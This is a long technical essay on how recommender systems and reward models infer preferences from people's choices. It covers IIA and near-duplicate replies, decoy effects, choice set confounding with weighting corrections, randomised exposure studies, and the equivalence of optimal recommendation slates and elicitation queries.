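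Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake. In a fifth grid, the person considers only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The robot's set also includes one route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person therefore demonstrates a long route through lava, and the robot assumes they considered the safer route and rejected it. The entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was less certain than it should have been, and the regret was 0.666. Users of an assistant could make the same kind of mistake. Someone who thinks a travel assistant can only book paid accommodation will never ask it about house swaps, and the assistant should not infer from this that they dislike house swaps.

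The researchers suggest that systems should err towards assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice comes from small grids and mostly random sets, and it doesn't remove the harm in B2. The person who corrected the price in an email but left a clumsy closing sentence is a B2 case if the system assumes they considered every possible edit.

### Near-identical options

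Even a system that knows exactly which options a person weighed can misread the choice if its choice model is wrong. One source of error is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that made the logit model cut the cottage's share when a duplicate flat appeared. Formally, for any two choice sets C and D that both contain x and y:

P(x from C) / P(y from C) = P(x from D) / P(y from D)

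The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. When an identical red bus is added as an option, the logit model predicts that the chance of driving falls from one half to one third.

Language models can create the same problem with text. Suppose half the people who ask for a birthday message want a joke and half want something sincere. The model offers one joke and two sincere messages that differ by one adjective.

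| Reply | Logit prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Sincere message | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Sincere message with one word changed | 1/3 | 1/4 |

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. The mistake also distorts what a system learns. A logit model fitted to the actual shares, one half for the joke and one quarter for each sincere message, must give the joke a utility 0.69 higher than either sincere message, although joking and sincere messages are equally popular.

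The distortion can reverse a majority preference. In another example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people like one kind of reply and 40% like another. If a slate contains two replies of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular reply gets 30% of the choices and the third gets 40%, so a logit model scores the less popular kind higher. With one reply of each kind, it would have ranked them correctly. The risk grows as the model generating the replies gets better at producing what most people like, because popular replies then fill more of the slate and the choices for them are split more ways.

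Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the people choosing, and picked its own informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model learns from people's choices how to score answers. When each slate had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per slate, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The test used simulated choosers and a single question, though the researchers report similar results with other questions.

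One suggestion is to split each choice from a longer slate into several pairwise comparisons, which might be more reliable. Counting the chosen reply as beating each rejected one, the obvious way to do this, would not fix the 60–40 example. The less popular reply would beat each of the others in 40% of the choices and lose to each in 30%, so the model would still rank the less popular reply first.

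### Near-duplicates in preference data

Asking people to compare only two replies at a time prevents similar replies from splitting their choices within a slate, but near-duplicates can still distort what a system learns from many comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks replies by their average win rate against all the other replies in the data. Adding copies of one reply changes the set that every other reply is compared with.

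People might compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. They might prefer romance to art in 60% of comparisons, romance to food in 65%, and art to food in 80%. These percentages are possible when people have different tastes.

| Description | Average win rate | With a second food description |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Art | 60.0% | 66.7% |

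Adding a near-copy of the food description moves art ahead of romance, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. Art gains more from the addition because it does especially well against food.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others in the data. A reply's weight is the share of all possible replies that lie closer to it than to any other reply in the data. Near-duplicates therefore split roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. If the two food descriptions share one description's weight, romance ranks first again. They prove that under this weighting, adding a sufficiently close copy hardly changes the learned scores, and that the standard method lacks this property.

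A small test used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three groups of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest once the data included near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the scores for all three topics stayed about the same.

The proof assumes many comparisons for every pair of replies, but a newly generated reply often appears in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar replies first, though this could put a correct reply in the same group as one with a false sentence.

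It is unclear how common near-duplicates are in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of ideas from voting theory, says they arise structurally in generated language and treats robustness to them as a natural first test for reward learning. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They measured how similar the replies were by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

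*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the interpretation of these figures. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, but any two replies to the same request will look more alike than that because they share a topic. They also collected no human replies for comparison. The critique finds that the models' metaphors about time included many less common images alongside one dominant one, and that changing the prompt reliably makes replies more varied. It does not settle whether models are unusually repetitive.

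For a choice model, whether two replies are worded similarly matters less than whether the same people like both. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of replies, and the judges often disagreed. Two sincere birthday messages may therefore count as duplicates for one group of users but not for another.

### Decoys and compromises

Near-duplicates take choices mainly from the options they resemble. But adding an option that is clearly worse than a similar one can make the better one more popular, which is called the decoy effect. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give an example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. When people choose between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, 70% choose Paris and 30% choose London. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee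 rises to 40%.

The logit model cannot produce this result, because in that model a new option always takes some probability from every existing one. The same is true of any model in which each person assigns a fixed utility to each option and picks the highest. In such a model, adding the worse London trip could draw people away from the better one, but it could not make someone who preferred Paris switch to the better London trip.

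*Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) describes the compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to choose the good one. If the mediocre product is replaced with an outstanding one for $25, they are more likely to choose the excellent one. A company that recorded only the second choice could wrongly conclude that its customers are willing to pay more for quality.

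People may still have stable preferences despite these effects. De Peuter and colleagues build on a model in which people have only a rough sense of how much each option is worth, so they also compare the options attribute by attribute. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and this comparison raises the person's estimate of how much the trip with coffee is worth. The menu changes what the person believes about the options without changing their utilities.

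The researchers trained neural networks to approximate this model, which is too slow to calculate exactly, and compared it with the logit model on four sets of human choices. One version reduced prediction error, measured by negative log-likelihood, from 573 to 536 on choices among three hotels. An extended version reduced it from 103,669 to 99,147 on choices among rental properties. The designers of both sets chose the options to produce context effects. On choices among alternative-fuel cars, a simpler model that adjusts each attribute's weight to the menu did best, with an error of 7,290 compared with 7,414 for the logit model. The gains may therefore be smaller with ordinary menus. Some of what look like context effects in a company's records may instead arise because the system showed different menus to people with different tastes.

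Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can sometimes learn from choices despite such effects. For example, a customer might always take the middle-priced of three rentals. This customer never picks the cheapest rental in stock, because it can never be in the middle. Once the system has found that rental, it can offer it alongside any two others, and the customer will always pick the cheaper of the two. Each slate then works as a comparison between two rentals, so the system can rank the whole stock about as efficiently as a standard sorting method. But the system learns the order of prices and the customer's rule for choosing, which doesn't show that the customer likes cheaper rentals better. The proof also requires slates of a fixed size and options that differ along a single scale.

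### Learning the choice model from data

A system can try to learn a choice model instead of assuming one. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) introduces LCM4Rec, a method that estimates people's utilities and the distribution of the noise in their choices at the same time. The noise distribution determines how a new option affects the others. For two options with utilities of 3 and 1, the logit and exponomial models both give choice probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. Adding a third option with a utility of 2 reduces the weakest option's probability to 9.0% under the logit model and 5.3% under the exponomial model. Records of choices from different menus can therefore show which noise distribution fits better.

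LCM4Rec builds the distribution from a weighted sum of smooth curves. It adjusts the weights and the utilities to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Krause and Oosterhuis tested it on simulated data in which 500 users each made up to 500 choices from random sets of four items. They used three kinds of noise. One matched the logit model, another matched the exponomial model, and the third, a mixture of two bell curves, matched neither. The table shows how far each method's predicted choice probabilities were from the true ones, where zero is a perfect match.

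| True noise | Logit | Exponomial | LCM4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches logit | 0.028 | 7.952 | 0.085 |
| Matches exponomial | 1.491 | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Matches neither | 1.108 | 0.625 | 0.337 |

When one of the two standard models was correct, LCM4Rec did nearly as well as that model, and when neither was correct, it did best. But all three methods ranked the items about equally well, scoring between 0.996 and 0.997 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality. A company that only wants to know which rental to list first would gain little from LCM4Rec under these conditions.

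LCM4Rec had a clearer advantage when the competition was uneven. In a second test, the researchers showed 25 items alongside either the most popular or the least popular items. An item's estimated rank should not depend on its competitors. With exponomial noise, changing the competitors moved the 25 items by an average of 6.4 places under the logit model and 1.6 under LCM4Rec. With the mixed noise, the average shifts were 2.9 and 0.1 places.

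Few real users make 500 recorded choices, and Krause and Oosterhuis have not tested the method on real data. LCM4Rec also assumes that the noise is independent for each option. This rules out models such as the nested logit, which group similar options, so LCM4Rec does not solve the problem of the two sincere birthday messages. It cannot reproduce the decoy effect either, because it gives each option a fixed utility. Finally, it requires a record of which options each user considered. If a user reads only the first two of four items, LCM4Rec still treats the other two as considered and rejected.

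## Options selected to suit the person

When a system selects options by predicting what a person will like, an analyst can misjudge that person's preferences from their choices, even with the right choice model and an exact record of the options the person considered. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) uses the term choice set confounding for this bias, which arises when the options shown depend on the preferences the analyst wants to estimate. In each recorded choice, a person arrives, the system gives them a choice set, and they pick an option, but most analyses model only the last step.

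### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues imagine a population choosing pets. A quarter are cat people, who pick a dog one time in four, and the rest are dog people, who pick a dog three times in four. Nobody picks a fish, so adding fish to the menu changes no one's choice. But three quarters of cat people see a menu of cats and dogs only, while three quarters of dog people see a menu that also includes fish. With 1,600 people, the records come out like this:

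| Menu | Type of person | Number who see it | Number who pick a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | Cat people | 300 | 75 |
| Cat, dog | Dog people | 300 | 225 |
| Cat, dog, fish | Cat people | 100 | 25 |
| Cat, dog, fish | Dog people | 900 | 675 |

On the menu without fish, 300 of 600 people pick a dog, a share of 1/2. On the menu with fish, 700 of 1,000 do, a share of 7/10. The shares differ because the menu with fish went mostly to people who already liked dogs. If everyone saw the same menu, the share would be 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8, with or without fish. An analyst who has only the menus and the choices would wrongly conclude that offering fish makes dogs more attractive.

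The observed share is sure to equal the true average if either of two conditions holds for every person a, choice set C and option i:

Pr(C | a) = Pr(C), so the menu does not depend on the person

Pr(i | a, C) = Pr(i | C), so people facing the same menu all have the same choice probabilities

The pet shop violates both, as does any recommender system that personalises its menus for people with different tastes.

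Testing a model on new records from the same system will not reveal the error. A model in which the presence of fish makes dogs more popular still predicts those records well, because dog people still get the menu with fish. It fails only when the shop changes which customers see which menu. Tomlinson and colleagues reproduced this in simulations with 20 items. As they matched the menus more closely to people's tastes, uncorrected models got better at predicting choices from menus of the same kind and worse at predicting choices from random menus.

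The bias can take any form. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a population of logit choosers, each with fixed utilities, can produce any pattern of choice probabilities if the menus depend on the person. One way to reproduce a given pattern is to have a separate type of person for each menu. Each type sees only its own menu and has utilities that give the required probabilities. With three pets there are seven possible menus, so seven types are enough.

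The share of dogs rises from 1/2 to 7/10 when fish appear, which therefore looks like a decoy effect, although no one's judgement has changed. Without information about the choosers, no analysis can distinguish confounding from a genuine context effect.

Krause and Oosterhuis use a broader term, exposure bias, for cases where a system's earlier recommendations affect users' behaviour and therefore the records it learns from. Exposure bias can arise even if everyone has the same tastes. Suppose the travel assistant shows a flat 1,000 times and gets 50 bookings, and shows a houseboat 100 times and gets 10. A system that counts bookings ranks the flat first, though people book the houseboat twice as often when they see it. Dividing bookings by showings corrects this, and a suitable choice model can allow for how strong the other options on the slate were. Confounding remains after both corrections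 because they don't account for who saw the houseboat.

### Correcting the average

Inverse probability weighting, a standard method for estimating the effects of medical treatments, treats the menu as if it were the treatment. Each choice gets a weight:

weight = 1 / Pr(C | x)

Here x is what the analyst knows about the person, and Pr(C | x) is the probability that such a person sees menu C. A cat person has a 3/4 chance of seeing the menu without fish, so a cat person's choice from that menu gets a weight of 4/3. A dog person has a 1/4 chance of seeing it, so a dog person's choice gets a weight of 4. The 300 cat people count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, which are their true numbers in the population. Their choices of a dog count as 100 and 900, so the share of dogs is 1,000 out of 1,600, or 5/8. On the menu with fish the weights are swapped, and the share is again 5/8.

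The method works only if every kind of person has some chance of seeing every menu. The analyst must also know or correctly estimate how likely each person was to see their menu, given everything about them that influenced it. A company can meet this requirement by recording the data its recommender used. This is harder when people assemble their own menus by clicking around a shop, because age and gender hardly explain where they click. Rare menus also make the estimates unstable. If a cat person had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing fish, the choice of one who did see fish would count 1,000 times.

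Regression controls include the same information in the utilities instead. In the pet example, an analyst would estimate separate utilities for cat people and dog people. Cat people choose dogs 1/4 of the time on both menus and dog people 3/4 of the time, so the apparent effect of fish disappears. Regression gives choice probabilities for each kind of person as well as the average, but it requires more, because the known characteristics must account for all the relevant differences in taste and the choice model must be right. An analyst can also combine the two methods, so that only one method's assumptions need to hold, but the estimates are noisier.

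When nothing else is known about people, the options they were shown can hint at their preferences. In one example, nine out of ten people who see fish in the pet shop are dog people. If a film service offers one user two romances and another user two dramas, the first user probably prefers romances, and we can infer this before either user chooses a film. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore group people by the options they were shown and fit a separate choice model to each group. They assume that people and items fall into matching types, such as romance fans and romances, and that people see each item of their own type with one fixed probability and each other item with a lower one. The method can only predict the choices of people already in the records.

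They tried this on purchases from YOOCHOOSE, an online shopping dataset, treating everything a shopper viewed in a session as the menu. With between two and ten groups, the method fitted the recorded purchases much better than random groups of the same sizes did. It also fitted them better than a standard model that infers types of shopper from their choices alone. These comparisons did not test how well the models would predict choices from new menus. A large gap between p and q makes the groups easy to find, but if q is zero, romance fans never see a drama, so there is no record of how they would respond to one.

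### Evidence from commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Researchers have often used these surveys to test models of context effects. Among 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. Someone who took these figures at face value would conclude that being able to cycle makes driving alone more attractive.

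The menus, however, depended on the respondents' circumstances. The researchers who prepared the data counted walking as an option if the journey was under four miles, and driving if the respondent had a licence and the household had a car. People with different menus therefore differed in other ways too. If menus really changed people's choices, allowing for context effects should improve even a model that already accounts for personal characteristics. The table shows how much allowing for context effects improved the fit, measured by log-likelihood.

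| Choices | Ignoring personal characteristics | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 85 | 20 |
| Travel to shops | 96 | 29 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 |

Once the model allowed for personal characteristics, the remaining gains in the transport surveys were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). Confounding is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the original pattern, though this result doesn't rule out context effects.

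The gain hardly changed for Expedia, the travel booking site. Either context effects are real there, or the personal characteristics in the data, such as the number of children and the length of stay, are too weakly related to taste in hotels. These characteristics probably do affect which hotels Expedia lists, so weighting is more promising than regression. There were far too many possible lists to estimate a probability for each, so the researchers modelled the average features of a list, such as price and star rating, for each kind of traveller.

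After weighting, the estimated deterrent effect of high prices was much smaller in all four models the researchers tried. Suppose someone wants a four-star hotel near the beach, and Expedia lists ten of them. Price is one of the few differences left, so the person books the cheapest. In a model trained on many such bookings, travellers appear to care mostly about price. On a random list, many of the cheap hotels would be in the wrong place or of the wrong standard, and the same person would pay more to avoid them. It is therefore plausible that the correction should lower the estimated effect of price, but the researchers had no choices from random sets of hotels to check by how much.

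### What one person's choices leave out

So far the problem has come from averaging over many people. If the travel assistant keeps one traveller's records separate, other people's tastes cannot distort its estimate of that traveller's preferences. In the pet example, cat people pick dogs 1/4 of the time on either menu, so an analyst who knew who they were would get the right answer without weighting. For one person, the problem is coverage, because a system that selects options to suit someone may never learn how that person would respond to anything else.

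Weighting past records cannot reveal a preference for an option the system never offered. Suppose an assistant has offered a traveller a cottage 80% of the time, a flat 20% of the time and never a houseboat. The traveller would book 30% of the cottages and 60% of the houseboats offered. If the assistant offered cottages and houseboats equally often, the true booking rate would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. Estimating that rate by weighting the old records gives only the cottages' share, 0.15, because there are no houseboat records to weight.

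*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimate is too low by the expected reward from the options that never appeared, which is 0.30 here. Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce this error.

The method in effect gives a value of zero to options that were never shown. That is the lowest possible score if a booking scores 1 and a refusal 0, but the highest if a complaint scores −1 and no complaint 0. Sachdeva and colleagues show that, with rewards between −1 and 0, a system with unlimited data may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if the worse policy picks never-shown options at least 60% of the time.

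Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with options the system has never shown. The system can rule them out, but then it may never offer the person's favourite. It can guess their value from similar options or similar people, but the guess is only as reliable as the resemblance. Or it can limit how often a new policy picks them, which the researchers found particularly effective in their tests. None of these methods establishes whether the person would like an option they have never seen.

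People who use language models influence which options they see, because they write the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialist topics, receive detailed replies full of jargon, and like such replies more than other users do. If only experts ask these questions, their choices don't show which replies a patient would want.

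The researchers tested the effect of missing combinations on a well-known set of preference data. It contains ordinary requests, with replies judged for helpfulness, and requests meant to provoke harmful replies, with replies judged for harmlessness. They trained three kinds of reward model, each given the applicable standard as input, and used artificial labels added by other researchers to test them on pairings of request type and standard that were missing from the training data. All three were right just under 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the training data included more of these pairings. A model trained to disregard the type of request also did better, especially when few such pairings were available, but this training could not make up for their complete absence.

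Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of the problem. In another test, the preferred reply depended on both truthfulness and how well the reply followed instructions. The researchers tested the models on replies that tended to be high in one feature and low in the other. Accuracy was 64.5% for models trained on data where the two features were uncorrelated and 57.8% where their correlation was 0.9. The correlation across the whole dataset was 0.63, so ordinary preference data may make it hard to tell which of the two features people value.

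### Showing options at random

Randomised exposure means choosing some of the options people see at random, with known probabilities. The random part of the menu then doesn't depend on the person, and every option in the random pool has a chance of appearing.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, inserted random videos into users' recommendations for two weeks. The videos came from a pool of 7,583 that excluded advertisements and other spam. Each time the app recommended a list of videos to one of the selected users, there was a fixed probability, which Kuaishou keeps secret, that it would replace a randomly chosen video on the list with a random one from the pool. The users did not know. The final data cover 27,285 users and 1,186,059 showings of random videos, along with 12 kinds of reaction, such as likes and viewing time.

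That is about 43 random videos per user, or 0.6% of the pool. Each video appeared about 156 times on average, so the data can give a fair picture of its average appeal to these users, but they provide much less information about any one user. To predict how someone would react to the other 99.4% of the pool, a system still has to generalise from similar videos and similar people.

Randomising the order of a list can also correct mistaken conclusions. The Expedia data come from a release that included such an experiment, which Ursu (2016) analysed in *The Power of Rankings*. About a third of the 166,036 searches listed hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's own ranking. With Expedia's ranking, people were more likely to click on hotels near the top and more likely to book them after clicking. When the order was random, hotels near the top still got more clicks, but people who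 clicked on them were no more likely to book. The higher booking rate after a click under Expedia's ranking therefore arose because the ranking put suitable hotels first. Ursu estimated the average effect of position at $2.64, whereas an earlier study without randomisation had found effects as high as $35.

A drawback of randomisation is that people see more options that don't suit them. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) reports a week-long experiment at ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop. The experiment compared random recommendations with those of an algorithm that learns from clicks.

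| Items | Click rate, random | Click rate, algorithm | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 0.50% | 30% |
| Men's | 0.51% | 0.67% | 24% |
| Women's | 0.48% | 0.64% | 25% |

These random recommendations came from pools of only 34 to 80 items, so choosing at random from a whole catalogue could be worse for users. Replacing one video on a list, as Kuaishou did, should affect them less than randomising everything. Clicks are an imperfect measure of what users lose, and the loss may vary from person to person. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) proposes that each user has a point beyond which more unfamiliar items stop helping and may reduce engagement or relevance.

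*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how random recommendations would affect engagement on Netflix, without imposing them on anyone. It fits a choice model to the viewing of two million members in the United States, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. The model predicts that entirely random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, and that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. In both cases, members could still search for titles or resume ones they had started.

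The estimate assumes that, among members the recommender cannot distinguish, differences in what it shows them are unrelated to taste. Weighting and regression rely on similar assumptions. The researchers tested the model with an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch between had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

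Their results also suggest how large confounding can be. A member who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average member who is not. In the model, 51.3% of this difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to members who were already more likely to watch them. Another 41.9% arises because the recommendation has a larger effect on those members than on others, and only 6.8% is the effect showing the title would have on an average member. Attributing the whole difference to the recommendation would overstate its effect about twofold.

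### Measuring what a title adds at Netflix

Another Netflix method uses random exposure directly. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask how much engagement the service would lose if it removed a title and the recommender filled its place with the next-best choice. If 5% of members watch a crime series when Netflix recommends it, but 4% would have watched the replacement, the series adds one percentage point. The raw figure of 5% includes viewing that a similar title would have attracted.

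For this method, part of the recommender deliberately varies what it shows and records the probability of each selection. To estimate what would happen without the crime series, analysts find the occasions when it happened to show what a recommender without the series would have shown, which is the usual first choice or, if that was the series, the second. They average the results, weighting each occasion by the inverse of its recorded probability and dividing by the total weight, as in the pet example. The difference between this average and the normal recommender's is the series's contribution. Comparing results at the same position on the page keeps a prominent place from being mistaken for quality.

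In practice, Netflix's recommender works in stages, each choosing from a shorter list that the previous stage produced. Re-running every stage without one title would be expensive, so Guo and colleagues use a simpler formula:

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is the gain from showing the title when it is a candidate, and universality is the share of sessions in which it is a candidate. A documentary that adds 4 points in 5% of sessions contributes 0.2 points overall, while a comedy that adds 0.5 points in 80% of sessions contributes 0.4. The formula distinguishes a title that few people get the chance to see from one that adds little when people see it.

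Guo and colleagues checked the method against 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows of titles from members' homepages and measured the loss of engagement. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. The researchers treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which caps each weight at 10,000. The cap makes the estimates more stable by keeping a few rare events from dominating them, but it introduces some bias. After the method showed one title's contribution falling suddenly while those of similar titles held steady, engineers discovered that the recommender had been misattributing the title's positive signals.

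These figures describe rows and titles across many members. The analysis requires at least 100 observations of each row. A member who opened Netflix once a day would take more than three months to supply enough for one row, and their tastes might change in that time.

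## Options put forward in order to learn

Random recommendations fill gaps in a system's records, but many of them reveal little about the person who sees them. A system that already has some idea of what a person might want can instead pick options whose acceptance or rejection would resolve its remaining uncertainty. Researchers call this active preference elicitation. When a system recommends a slate of several options, it can often learn this way without making its recommendations worse.

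### A slate as a question

Suppose the travel assistant can show two rentals at a time, and thinks a traveller is equally likely to want quiet or to want the centre. It has four rentals in stock, with these utilities:

| Rental | Wants quiet | Wants the centre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cabin in the hills | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B, a flat in the old town | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, a house in the suburbs | 7 | 7 | 7 |
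| D, a similar house nearby | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

C and D have the highest averages. If the assistant shows those two, every traveller picks C and gets 7, so the assistant learns nothing about the traveller's type. If it shows A and B, each traveller picks the one worth 10 to them, which reveals their type.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, measure the value of a slate in two ways. The expected utility of selection (EUS) treats the slate S as a recommendation. It is the average utility of whatever the person picks:

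EUS(S) = sum over x in S of P(x from S) × EU(x, given that the person chose x)

EU is expected utility, averaged over what the system believes about the person. The expected posterior utility (EPU) treats the slate as a question. The person's pick serves only as an answer, which the system uses to recommend the best option y in its whole stock:

EPU(S) = sum over x in S of P(x from S) × max over y of EU(y, given that the person chose x)

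The expected value of information (EVOI) is the EPU minus the value of the best recommendation the system could make without asking. Here that recommendation is C, with a value of 7.

| Slate | EUS | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| A and C | 8.5 | 10 | 3 |
| C and D | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The assistant learns as much from offering A and C as from offering A and B. Only travellers who want the centre pick C over A, so the assistant can recommend B to them next. But the slate of A and C is a worse recommendation, because those travellers get 7 from it instead of 10.

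### Why the best slate is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, among slates of a given size, the one with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, and that its EUS and EPU are equal. They assume that the person must take one of the options and always takes their favorite. But a slate can be the best question without being the best recommendation, as A and C show.

The proof starts from the fact that a slate's EPU is never lower than its EUS, since the system can always respond to a choice by recommending the chosen option again. It then uses a step called query iteration, which replaces each option on a slate with the option the system would recommend if the person chose it. Applied to A and C, the step keeps A, because someone who picks A wants quiet, and replaces C with B, because someone who picks C wants the centre. If T(S) is the new slate, then:

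EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S)

With the old slate, the system uses each person's answer to decide which recommendation to give them. The new slate shows all those recommendations at once, and each person picks their favourite. That favourite is at least as good for them as the recommendation the system would have assigned.

No slate is a better question than S*, the best slate to recommend. Query iteration turns any slate Q into a slate with an EUS of at least EPU(Q). Since no slate has a higher EUS than S*, EPU(Q) is at most EUS(S*), which in turn is at most EPU(S*).

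The result counts against the common practice of listing the options with the highest averages. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that such a list is the best slate if people pick from it at random. C and D would then yield 6.95, and A and B only 5. The proof also works when Q contains options that don't exist, because query iteration replaces them with real ones. So for a single question, a system gains nothing by asking people to compare imaginary rentals.

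### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers one question followed by one recommendation. When the system can ask several questions, the best first question may be one that has no value by itself. Suppose there are four equally likely types of traveller, each with one ideal rental that is worth 10 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise rental is worth 7 to all. If the assistant can ask only one question, the best slate pairs an ideal rental with the compromise, for an average of 7.75. The assistant could instead show two poor rentals, one slightly better for the first two types and the other for the last two. The answer would narrow the traveller to two types, but an ideal rental would still be worth only 5 on average, so the assistant would still recommend the compromise. A second question could then identify the traveller's type and raise the average to 10. If the assistant starts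 with the best single slate instead, it can reach at most 8.5 after two questions.

In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) found a small effect of this kind with simulated users and 1,682 films. They measured regret, the utility a person loses by getting the recommended film instead of their favourite. Always asking the best single question reduced regret fastest over the first two questions, but took six questions to bring it from just under 0.3 to 0.03. A cruder method, which showed the favourite films of two randomly drawn user profiles, took five questions to do the same. Searching for the best question among only the five films with the highest averages took nine.

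Noisy choices also weaken the theorem, because people shown all the system's recommendations may not take the best one. If each inferior option has the same small probability of being a mistaken choice, the result still holds for slates up to a given size. Under the logit model, the EUS of the best slate to recommend can fall short of the EPU of the best question, but by no more than:

(1/β) × W((k − 1)/e)

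Here k is the number of options, β is the rationality parameter and W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·exp(x). With β = 1, the limit is 0.28 for two options and about 1.1 for ten. The limit is low because people often confuse options of nearly equal utility, which loses them little utility, and rarely confuse options whose utilities are far apart.

The best slate to recommend and the best question to ask can differ when choices are very noisy. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, so choices are close to random. The best pair to recommend is the two options with the highest average utilities, but the best pair to ask about is two extreme options. This is probably because the user answers fairly reliably only when the options differ sharply. Even that question has an EVOI of only 0.02.

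The theorem also assumes that people have fixed utilities that their choices can reveal. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while deciding. A traveller with no prior view about quiet may form one while comparing two of the assistant's suggestions, a cabin and a city flat. The EVOI calculation would then treat that preference as one the slate had revealed, even though the slate had helped to create it.

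### One proposal and a fixed outside option

Many assistants make one proposal at a time, and the person can decline it. If the outside option is worth 3 to both types of traveller, the conflict between recommending and learning returns:

| Proposal | Wants quiet | Wants the centre | Average now | Average next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts (10) | Declines (3) | 6.5 | 10 |
| C | Accepts (7) | Accepts (7) | 7 | 7 |

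C is the better rental to offer, but the assistant would learn more about the person's preferences by showing A. The proof fails here because query iteration would replace the outside option with B, and the assistant can show only one rental. If it could show two, A and B would again be the best pair for both offering and learning.

Proposing A loses 0.5 now but gains 3 on the next booking, so it is worthwhile if the chance of another booking is more than one in six. But an unsuitable first proposal might make the traveller less likely to return. Similarly, a writing assistant that offers a single completion may have to risk suggesting an unwelcome sentence to find out what the writer likes.

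### Searching a large stock

Checking every possible slate soon becomes impractical. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, give computing times for 506 options. Finding the best question directly took two weeks. Finding the best slate to recommend took two days and, by the theorem, gives an equally good question. Repeated query iteration took 0.05 seconds, though it may stop at a slate that isn't the best.

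A greedy method, which adds whichever option raises the EUS most, took 0.93 seconds. Without noise, it guarantees at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and 63% for slates of any size. In the rental example, it picks C first and then adds A or B, for an EUS of 8.5 out of 10. One round of query iteration then turns that pair into A and B. But query iteration gets stuck if it starts from C and D, because every traveller picks C, so the assistant learns nothing and would recommend C again. To avoid this, Viappiani and Boutilier start from the favourites of several randomly drawn possible users.

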